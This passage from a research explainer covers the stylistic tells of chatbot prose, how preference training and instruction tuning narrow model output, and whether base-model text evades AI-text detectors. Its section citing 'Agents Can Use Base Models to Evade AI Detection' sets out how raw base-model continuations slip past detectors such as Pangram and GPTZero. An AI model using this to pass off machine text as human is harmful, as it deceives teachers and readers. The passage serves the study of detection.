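| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |

GPT-4o did not show this habit in these papers, but GPT-6-sol used "rather than" in every one. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers after a critical review, "rather than" fell slightly to 1.84, but "X, not Y" rose to 1.77. The "X, not Y" counts are rough because the search also matches unrelated commas. Three recent Claude models also used "rather than" in nearly every paper, though less often than the two newer GPT models.

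The pattern also appears outside research papers. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite an industry study of web articles, *AI tells*, in which GPT-6 Astra used this corrective phrasing about 12 times as often as people did. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines the same phrasing in Mandarin.

The evidence on triads, lists of exactly three things, is much weaker. Russell's expert readers named them as a clue, but only from impression, and none of these studies counts them. The nearest measurement is Reinhart's figure for words joined by "and", which covers pairs. Fixed phrases are easier to count. "One of the most" appears 2,787 times in the machine-written texts of *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) and 870 times in the human ones.

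The evidence for tidy endings in articles also comes from the experts' impressions, but researchers have measured something similar in fiction. *StoryScope* (2026), which Reinhart's list summarises, extracted features of plot, perspective and theme from 5,000-word stories. The machine-written stories explained their themes too much and tended to have a single, tidy plot, while the human ones moved around more in time and left characters' choices more morally ambiguous. The list also describes an experiment by Hamilton and Mimno (2026) in which four models wrote 20,000 stories and often reused the same kinds of details. Nearly 90% of the stories had a name like Elias or Elara, a setting like a lighthouse, or a profession like clockmaker.

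Headings, bold type and bulleted lists are the habits most people notice first in a chatbot's reply. They are weak clues in an essay or article, because many people use them and a writer can remove them in seconds. Experiments on telling one chatbot from another show that detectors can work without them.

### Differences between chatbots

"AI style" covers several related styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It correctly identified which chatbot wrote new responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

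They then removed possible clues one at a time in a similar test with four smaller tuned models. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models had to answer in one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they had to write plain text without lists or bold. Shuffling the words of each response made little difference, so the classifier could get most of its accuracy from word choice alone. Yet accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the responses, and above chance on summaries. Because rephrasing and translation change the words, the classifier must also have been able to use the content, such as which points a response makes and in how much detail.

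Openings are especially revealing. Given only the first token of a response, the classifier was right about half the time, perhaps because some chatbots often begin with "Certainly!" and others with "Based on the text". Sampling settings were much harder to identify. The best accuracy at telling apart two sampling methods used with the same model was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Base models also differ from each other, but less. The classifier identified which of four base models had written a text 87.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the tuned versions. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the tuned models answered chat requests while the base models continued web pages. Most of the gap comes from one pair, Llama and Qwen, which the classifier told apart 97.8% of the time for the tuned versions and 81.7% for the base ones. For most other pairs, the tuned and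 base accuracies were within two points of each other. Some of the differences between models therefore seem to come from pretraining, with post-training adding to them.

Sun and colleagues found ChatGPT's explanations more detailed and Claude's more direct. The linguist Karolina Rudnicka compared texts about diabetes and found that ChatGPT wrote "glucose" where Gemini wrote "blood sugar", according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. In *StoryScope*'s fiction, GPT models wrote too many dream sequences and Claude's plots hardly escalated. Models from one company can differ too. Another study on Reinhart's list found more approval and admiration in GPT-4o's prose than in human writing, but flatter emotions in GPT-5's.

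### A passage with its tells marked

This invented passage packs many of these habits into 74 words.

> The old market hall is **not just a building but a testament** to the town's resilience. Traders arrive before dawn, **filling the aisles** with **colour, noise and warmth**. The **restoration** of the roof **underscores** the council's **commitment** to **preservation**, **transforming a crumbling relic** into a **vibrant** hub. Challenges remain, from rising rents to shifting habits. Yet as the lights flicker on each morning, **one thing is clear: the market's story is far from over.**

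| Words | Tell | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "not just a building but a testament" | Contrast | Count: "not only/just/merely X but Y" was 1.5 times as common in language-processing papers in 2026 as in 2019 |
| "filling the aisles", "transforming a crumbling relic" | Participial clauses | Count: 5.3 times the human rate in GPT-4o |
| "restoration", "commitment", "preservation" | Nominalisations | Count: 2.1 times the human rate in GPT-4o |
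| "underscores", "vibrant" | Favourite words | Count: about 107 times the human rate for "underscore" in GPT-4o, and 92 times for "vibrant" in GPT-4o Mini |
| "colour, noise and warmth" | Triad | Impression of expert readers |
| "one thing is clear ..." | Tidy, hopeful ending | Impression of expert readers |

The passage is a caricature. Two participial clauses in 74 words is a rate of 27 per 1,000, three times GPT-4o's own.

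### Why one tell proves little

Every phrase in that passage was ordinary English long before chatbots existed. Rodriguez Louro opened her article on AI writing with a run of "It's not just ..." sentences, then told readers she had written them herself to imitate AI.

Take participial clauses, one of the strongest grammatical tells. A 500-word human passage contains 0.85 of them on average and a GPT-4o passage about 4.5. If they fell at random, 57% of human passages would have at least one, as would 99% of GPT-4o's. Finding one is therefore almost no evidence. Five or more would occur in 46% of GPT-4o's passages but only 0.2% of human ones, which is strong evidence. (In reality some authors love the construction, so the human figure would be higher.)

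Rare words seem to be an exception. "Underscores" was about 29 times as common in MDPI articles in 2025 as in 2021. If chatbots caused the whole rise, about 97% of the 2025 articles that contain the word wouldn't have contained it otherwise. But that estimate assumes no researcher has picked the word up from reading chatbot prose. And 77% of the 2025 articles don't contain "underscores", so its absence is only weak evidence that an article was written without a chatbot.

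Combining tells works much better than relying on one. If ten features were each twice as common in machine text, and they occurred independently, a text with all ten would be 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000, times as likely to turn up among machine texts as among human ones. Real features aren't independent, though. Formal writing has more nominalisations and fewer contractions whoever wrote it, so a government report can have several tells just because it is formal. A classifier can allow for some of this by learning which combinations are unusual for people, but what it learns depends on its training texts. Reinhart's random forest for GPT-4o was about 98% accurate on texts like those in its training set, but 71% accurate on scientific abstracts, where the machine-written half came from GPT-3.5.

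## Why does training on human preferences narrow what a model writes?

Training on human preferences can turn a slight but consistent taste among raters into a strong tendency in the model. It can also cause mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers or phrasings. Instruction tuning, which comes before preference training, also reduces variety, and in some models it has the larger effect.

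### What RLHF optimises

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF adjusts a model to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x, it looks for the response probabilities π that maximise

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y, and π<sub>ref</sub> gives the starting model's probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y)) over the responses the new model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging.

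Without the penalty, the best solution would be to give all the probability to the highest-scoring response. Something like this happened to a GPT model that researchers trained to write text with positive sentiment. Its stories drifted towards wedding parties no matter how they began.

With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice.

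Suppose the starting model uses a certain phrasing 5% of the time, and that phrasing earns a reward 1 higher than every alternative. With β at 0.25, the formula multiplies the phrasing's weight by e<sup>4</sup>, about 54.6. That raises its weight from 0.05 to 2.73, against 0.95 for everything else, so its probability rises to about 74%.

| Probability of the phrasing | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
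|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 74% | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A reward advantage of 1 is not extreme. Reward models are usually based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r<sub>B</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>)). Under this model, an advantage of 1 means that raters choose the phrasing in 73% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the same preference would lead the trained model to use the phrasing 99.9% of the time.

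The penalty for moving away from the starting model does little to protect variety in short answers. If training makes the model always give one response, the penalty is β ln(1/p), where p is the probability that response started with. With β = 0.25, that is only 0.17 for a one-word answer that started at 50%. For one exact 400-token essay with an average surprise of 2 nats per token, it is 200, far more than any plausible reward. This helps explain why chatbots don't produce the same essay word for word, even though they reuse openings, names and turns of phrase.

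### Typicality bias

The formula doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses that have the same reward. If three equally good jokes about coffee start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they keep those probabilities. Yet tuned models tend to tell the same joke repeatedly.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that the jokes don't really get the same reward, because raters favour familiar text. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things they have seen before or can process easily. Zhang and colleagues call this preference typicality bias, and they write the reward, apart from noise, as

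r = r<sub>true</sub> + α log π<sub>ref</sub>(y)

The first part is how good the response really is. The second is a bonus for text that the base model finds likely, and α sets its size. Since exp(α log π<sub>ref</sub> / β) is the same as π<sub>ref</sub> to the power α/β, the solution becomes

π*(y) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y)<sup>γ</sup> exp(r<sub>true</sub>/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the power greater than 1. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the power is 3. Cubing the jokes' probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The favourite joke goes from half of the answers to more than three quarters, even though it is no better than the others. This is like sampling at a temperature of one third, except that it applies to whole responses instead of single tokens.

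To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal scores for correctness. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher score for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, and both were far too large to be due to chance.

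This is good evidence that raters prefer more predictable text, but when two responses are equally correct, the more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised. In that case, the rater is rewarding quality. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood per token, while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole response.

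Typicality bias also can't explain most of the words that tuned models overuse, such as "nuanced". It favours text that is already likely under the base model, so by itself it should usually make rare words rarer.

### What raters reward

One possibility is that raters like those words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and compared the continuations. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, and the base version used it 0.6 times. For "underscore", the figures were 125 and 4.3. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did.

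Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer abstracts with more of these words. The tuned Llama wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract, and they picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the words and the other had few. They left out versions with the most notorious words, such as "delve", because readers might recognise them. Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so they recruited 400 people there, most of them in Africa. After they excluded inattentive participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words.

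The result is weaker than it looks. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person contributed up to 20. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests whether the share differs from zero, when it should test against 50%. By that analysis's figures, 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", raters chose it slightly less than half the time (46.6%).

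If the preference is real, it could matter despite being small. On the Bradley-Terry scale, winning 52.4% of comparisons means a reward advantage of about 0.1. That advantage would raise a phrasing's probability from 5% to only 7% with β at 0.25, but to 26% with β at 0.05. Readers would probably notice the resulting habit, even though the preference is too small to see in a few ratings.

Juzek and Ward can't say why raters might like these words. Hurried raters may treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality when they judge unfamiliar text. Follow-up work has not supported the suggestion that the words are more common in the raters' own varieties of English. Most raters are young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the models may have sped up an existing change in the language.

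Formatting is easier to connect to ratings, because anyone can count emojis or bullet points in the preferred responses. Juzek and Ward cite research in which subtle differences in raters' preferences about features such as bold type and emojis substantially changed how models behaved. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find such preferences without guessing them in advance. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text into features people can interpret, to identify what distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what could be predicted about raters' choices.

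The datasets also conflict, so raters do not all share one taste. Developers who train on different sets of ratings may get rather different styles. This may be one reason chatbots from different companies are so easy to tell apart.

Raters also seem to reward pleasantness more than originality. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares four-line poems by the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and two tuned versions. For each of four topics, separate groups of people judged which poems were most original, which were most pleasant and which they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. These figures are rough because there were only 15 poems per topic, but they suggest how a model could become blander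 as its ratings rise.

### The wrong model in "Mysteries of mode collapse"

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse spread partly through a mistake. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, describes how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave confident, repetitive answers where the base model, davinci, spread its probability over many answers. The post included experiments with random numbers. Its original title mistakenly named RLHF as the cause.

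Janus then heard from several credible sources that text-davinci-002 had never been through RLHF. The post now has a correction at the top and a new title. Janus admitted being surprised and not remembering how the assumption had arisen.

OpenAI had in fact fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, presents early experiments in which text-davinci-002 collapsed more than OpenAI's RLHF model. In some cases, RLHF models spread probability more widely than base models did.

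The correction shows that mode collapse doesn't require reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause. Training a model to imitate only the outputs that raters like best also shifts probability towards the raters' taste. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* points out that OpenAI's other method used the same human feedback data.

### Which stage removes the variety?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared instruction tuning with RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitating human-written summaries and then with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

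After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Kirk and colleagues believe the increased similarity across different posts was the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes text on different subjects towards one style. A third measure, of whether outputs contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. A preliminary test of models that follow general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures work poorly on long answers.

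When Kirk and colleagues raised β from its usual 0.05, the summaries became both worse and less varied. This contradicts the formula, under which a higher β should keep the model closer to its starting point and so preserve more variety. The formula gives the best possible solution to the objective, which a real training run may not reach.

Because Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the base model, their experiment can't show how much variety instruction tuning had already removed. Zhang and colleagues measured it by comparing poems from successive versions of Tülu 3 70B. They scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between poems written from the same prompt. The base model scored 45.4%, the instruction-tuned version 20.8%, and the version after preference training 10.8%. Instruction tuning removed more than twice as many points as preference training did, though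 preference training nearly halved the remaining diversity.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a similar pattern in Olmo 3, a family of models with every training stage publicly released. They compared three lines of 7-billion-parameter models that start from the same base model. The Think line learned from 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line then trained on 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

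The table shows how diversity of meaning changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. Olmo's preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same goal as RLHF but trains the model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model.

| Line | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
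|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruction tuning removed the most variety in both of the lines that included it. Preference training removed little in the Think line, perhaps because little was left to remove, but in the Instruct line it removed 23% of the base model's diversity. Reinforcement learning alone barely reduced the diversity of the RL-Zero models, but they were rewarded for correct mathematics, and a reward based on human taste may have a different effect. Even rewards for correct answers can narrow a model sharply. On school mathematics problems, the final stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

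The first two lines are hard to compare directly because Instruct started from the instruction-tuned version of Think. Karouzos and colleagues sampled everything at temperature 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Both choices could affect the exact percentages.

Some of the variety was lost because the model gave fewer wrong answers. For example, a model that gives 16 different answers to the same sum becomes less varied if it learns to get it right every time. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of short programming problems, and 83% remained on instructions with checkable rules, such as a required format.

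### Random numbers and games

West and Potts compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions on tasks where predictability is a disadvantage. The simplest was to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people tend to, and Meta's own tuned version chose it most of the time. The base models spread their answers much more evenly, although 7 was still their most common choice. We would expect this if training sharpened a preference the base models already had.

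When the models had to write ten random numbers in a row, the tuned models' sequences most often contained no repeats. The base models' sequences most often contained three, which is also the most common number in truly random sequences of that kind.

The models also played games against a program that had access to the probability of each of their possible moves. In rock paper scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. Each model's score is the percentage of rounds it won minus the percentage it lost.

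| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, instruction tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, after preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Here preference training clearly contributes to the drop between the base and preference-trained Tülu versions. It accounts for about two thirds of the drop in rock paper scissors and a little under half in hide and seek. The penalty also does least to preserve variety in short answers, such as a single reply to "pick a number".

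### Instruction data, templates and product choices

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate its examples, so how varied its output is depends heavily on how varied those examples are. Kirk and colleagues used summaries by many Reddit users, while the Think line of Olmo 3 used answers from just two models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that imitation has no built-in tendency towards mode collapse and that outputs can even be too varied, depending on the model and the data.

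Synthetic data makes it harder to tell whether instruction tuning or preference training narrows a model's writing. The chatbot that wrote the examples had probably been through preference training itself, so an effect attributed to instruction tuning could have begun with that chatbot's RLHF. Juzek and Ward's comparison of word counts has a related weakness, because their tuned Llama had been through both kinds of training and they assume that instruction tuning doesn't cause word overuse.

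The chat format may also narrow the output. A tuned model's input contains markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers significantly restrict what a model writes in tasks such as completing a story, even at high temperatures.

Companies also want some of the narrowing. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" a probability of 20%. Sampling from those probabilities would produce "yes" about four times out of five and "no" the rest of the time, but a useful assistant should say "probably" every time.

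Business decisions may also shape a model's tone. *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, attributes the dullness of chatbot prose to both mode collapse and deliberate tuning for commercial use and public relations. This is plausible, since a company can choose its training examples and tell its raters what to look for. But it is an opinion, and none of the experiments here separates the effect of a company's intentions from that of its raters' taste.

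### Do different chatbots give the same answers?

If many companies train on similar data and preferences, their models may converge. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

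Some of the overlap was word for word. When prompted to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Two answers can score above 0.8 for similarity even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and found that between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Two answers about phone cases, for example, will share a subject and a format even if they propose different things. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't fully explain their similarity. Nobody has collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the similarity is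 specific to machines.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models and found the river in 80.5% of the answers. In answers that Jiang's team shared with Schaeffer's, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Most of the models mainly used one idea, and many others appeared occasionally. Metaphors for time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried, so the example exaggerates the general problem.

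None of these figures compares a tuned model with its own base version, so they can't show that RLHF caused the convergence. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or synthetic data as possible causes, but don't settle the question. The river is an old metaphor, and a base model might well use it often too.

### Low variety and a recognisable style

A model can have little variety without having a recognisable style. If it answers every request for a random number with 7, it has no variety, but nobody could tell a single 7 from a person's answer. A model can also have a recognisable style when its content varies, for example if it invents a thousand different plots but uses participial clauses and the word "underscores" throughout every one.

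The formula suggests why one problem can occur without the other. Typicality bias makes the most likely response to a prompt even more likely, but that response differs between prompts. It might be a river for one and the number 7 for another. A reward for a trait such as rich vocabulary or a cheerful tone applies to nearly every prompt, so the same trait appears in both a cover letter and a ghost story.

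Experiments show that training can affect some kinds of variety differently from others. On story prompts, the final Think version of Olmo 3 scored higher than the base model for variety of wording (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for variety of meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). Another model judged its stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. Kirk and colleagues found a large loss of variety among summaries of the same post, but only a small loss among summaries of different posts, where a general style would show up.

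Different chatbots can also share ideas while keeping their own styles. Sun and colleagues' classifier could nearly always tell which chatbot had written a response, even though such models often give similar answers. A high similarity score doesn't show what the responses have in common because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, it could come from the same idea, a shared house style, or just the same request.

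For someone judging a single text, style is a more useful clue than low variety. Low variety can help a detector that measures predictability, but a reader mostly notices it when several texts answer the same prompt, as when a teacher marks thirty essays on one question. Zhang and colleagues asked a chatbot three times for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In each story, a woman called Elara had vanished, her side of the bed was cold, and a man called Liam wondered why. A reader who saw only one of these stories might well believe that a person had written it.

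## Does text from base models pass as human?

Commercial detectors classify most text from base models as human, and ordinary readers could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. Detectors trained on base-model text do much better. Current detectors therefore seem to fail because of what they were trained on, at least for the fairly small base models that researchers can run.

### The same opening, two versions of a model

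Xu and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 256 human-written and 256 machine-written passages in public collections, mostly news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and text about books. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B then wrote one continuation per sentence, and GPTZero and Pangram scored only the new text.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of this test in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They used longer openings, about 75 to 100 tokens, from abstracts, short stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news. Their models came from several open families and ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human author's own continuation.

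| Test | What the figures measure | Detector | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, human openings | Average probability of being human | GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| | | Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |
| Anand and colleagues, all models | Share of texts flagged as AI | GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |
| | | Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |

The gaps were similar for Qwen3-8B and for machine-written openings. Continuations looked slightly more human after a human opening than after a machine-written one. A small difference makes sense for a model that continues in the style of the text it is given, because a single sentence gives it little style to copy.

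Xu and colleagues also trained the tuned models further on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using ordinary next-token prediction. The models' continuations regained much of their resemblance to human text, although the training involved no detector and no instruction to sound human. Both versions of a model have the same size and design, so the gap in how they write comes from post-training.

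Anand and colleagues discarded degenerate base-model text, such as garbled output, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help choose among the rest. Without this step, some base-model text might have escaped detection because it was too broken to resemble a chatbot's. Xu and colleagues describe no such filter and found a similar gap, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on filtering.

The prompt matters more. In Anand's main test, the base model got the opening of the text, usually with a short label such as "The following is a short story", while the tuned model got a chat request that named the topic and the words to begin with. To test the effect of this difference, the researchers gave three tuned models the same raw text as their base versions. The tuned models' detection rates were still higher, by 90 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, 51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 31 for Qwen2.5-7B. The average gap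 on Pangram in the main test was 89 points, so the chat request may account for much of the difference in Llama and Qwen but hardly any in Gemma. The lack of a chat request may also explain why tuned Llama looked a little more human in Xu's test, where both versions received the same bare sentence.

*Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) reports similar results from a small check with another version of the detector, Pangram 4. Pangram 4 left most raw base-model text unflagged and flagged text from larger models less often.

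### Undetectable, or untrained for?

Pangram treats base-model text as outside its detector's scope, according to Dhingra and Pruthi. Customers therefore have reason not to rely on the detector for such text, but a different detector might be able to catch it.

A classifier that has only learned to separate human writing from chatbot writing must still label unfamiliar text as one or the other. It will probably label text without the usual features of chatbot writing as human, because the human half of the training data covers every kind of writing, good and bad.

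Other detectors can have the opposite default. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) presents DivEye, a detector that measures how the predictability of words varies through a text. It flagged nearly all of 500 texts made of random tokens as machine-written, though neither a person nor a chatbot would normally write such texts.

The oldest evidence that software can recognise base-model text comes from GPT-2, a base model. When OpenAI released the largest version in 2019, it also released a classifier trained on GPT-2's output, which identified that output with about 95% accuracy. This is the free RoBERTa detector that later did so badly in Jabarian and Imas's tests. It had learned to recognise GPT-2 in one collection of text and didn't work well on other models and genres.

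The RAID collection allows a more direct comparison. It includes GPT-2 and both the base and chat versions of MPT-30B and Mistral-7B. In the original 2024 study, detectors generally had more trouble detecting text from base models, especially when the models sampled words at random with a penalty for repetition.

Yet base models wrote about a third of RAID's machine text, and Pangram 3.3 missed less than 1% of all the machine text in the company's own test. Even if every miss was base-model text, Pangram must have caught about 97% of that third, which is hard to reconcile with its results on Llama-3-8B. One possible reason is that models generated half of RAID's text by always picking the most likely word, which makes base models repeat themselves. Another is that RAID has been public since 2024, so detectors may have trained on similar text. Pangram 4 had a much higher miss rate in Visokay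 and colleagues' test, so it could have missed much more of the base-model text there.

*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* provides the clearest recent test. The researchers collected text from eight versions of Olmo-3-7B, from the base model to fully tuned ones, in several genres and with different sampling settings. They trained one detector on three quarters of the text from all eight versions, together with human text, and tested it on the rest. The detector was 97.33% accurate for the base model and 100% accurate for some of the tuned versions. Reinhart and colleagues' random forest was nearly as accurate on base-model text.

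Base-model text differs measurably from human text, and current commercial detectors miss it largely because they haven't learned those differences. But the task was easier in these experiments than it would be in practice, because each detector had been trained on text from the models in the test. A detector for general use would have to recognise text from base models it hadn't been trained on.

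An accuracy of 97% is also too low to justify accusing anyone. Suppose a detector catches 97.33% of base-model essays and wrongly flags 2.67% of human ones. If 1% of a school's essays come from base models, only about 27% of the essays the detector flags will be from base models. The real share of base-model essays is probably far smaller than 1%, since base models are awkward to use and few students have heard of them. A company that trained its detector to catch base-model text might therefore gain very little and wrongly flag more people, which would be a sensible reason to leave base models out of scope even if their text is detectable.

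### How closely base models follow human text

Anand and colleagues also compared base-model and human text without a detector. They built a searchable collection of about 3.5 terabytes of text, nearly all from before 2023. For each word in a passage, they found the longest run of words starting with that word that appeared in the collection, and averaged the lengths.

| Genre | Human | Base | Tuned |
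|---|---|---|---|
| News | 11.7 words | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

In all five genres, base models reused existing wording more than tuned models did and less than people did. But the human figures are inflated because the collection includes some of the sources of the human passages, so a passage could match itself. The three figures are close together for the opinion pieces, which had less of this overlap.

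The difference between base and tuned models is more reliable, since neither kind of model wrote anything in the collection. It fits what Reinhart's team found about grammar, where the differences from human text "were largest for instruction-tuned models" (Carnegie Mellon University, *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*). But a longer match doesn't prove that a text is better or more natural, since a base model that had memorised a news story would score very well.

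### Readers and GPT-3

The best evidence on whether readers can recognise base-model text is old, and much of it comes from OpenAI's test of GPT-3's news articles, each about 200 words long. Eight versions of the model wrote articles from the same titles and subtitles. For comparison, the researchers added deliberately bad articles from a small model that got no example articles and used more random sampling.

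| Source of the machine articles | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| Smallest GPT-3 model (125 million parameters) | 76% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 60% |
| 13 billion parameters | 55% |
| Largest GPT-3 model (175 billion) | 52% |

Readers could easily identify the bad articles, so they were paying attention. Their accuracy mostly fell as the models got bigger, and for the largest one it was 52%, little better than guessing. Accuracy was also 52% on longer articles of about 500 words.

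Clark, August and colleagues (2021) found much the same in *All That's "Human" Is Not Gold*, using stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained readers were right about 58% of the time on GPT-2's text and 50% on GPT-3's. As mentioned earlier, brief training hardly helped in this experiment. Readers often gave contradictory reasons for their answers. One might take a spelling mistake as a sign of a human author, and another as a sign of a machine.

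These readers were much like the general public in the chatbot studies, who also did badly. Nobody has given base-model text to readers like Russell's five experts. The experts might do badly too, because many of their clues, such as overused words and tidy endings, come from post-training. But base-model text may contradict itself or stray from its point over several paragraphs, and a careful editor might well notice.

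### Sampling that fools people but not software

Whether base-model text looks human also depends on how the decoder picks each word. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text Is Easiest when Humans Are Fooled* (Ippolito, Duckworth et al., 2020) showed this with GPT-2. It compared sampling from the whole vocabulary with two methods that cut off unlikely words, top-p and top-k. Top-k keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens, such as 40.

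People recognised the text most easily when the model sampled from its whole vocabulary, because it sooner or later picked an absurd word that could give the text away. Cutting off the unlikely words, as top-k sampling does, removed those mistakes, and even expert readers misjudged passages of several sentences more than 30% of the time. But the cut-off also made the text easier for a trained classifier to detect, because common words turn up too often and rare ones almost disappear. Software can measure that imbalance over a whole passage even when no single sentence looks wrong to a reader.

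*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* gives figures for GPT-2's continuations of web pages.

| How the decoder chose each token | Perplexity | Texts stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|
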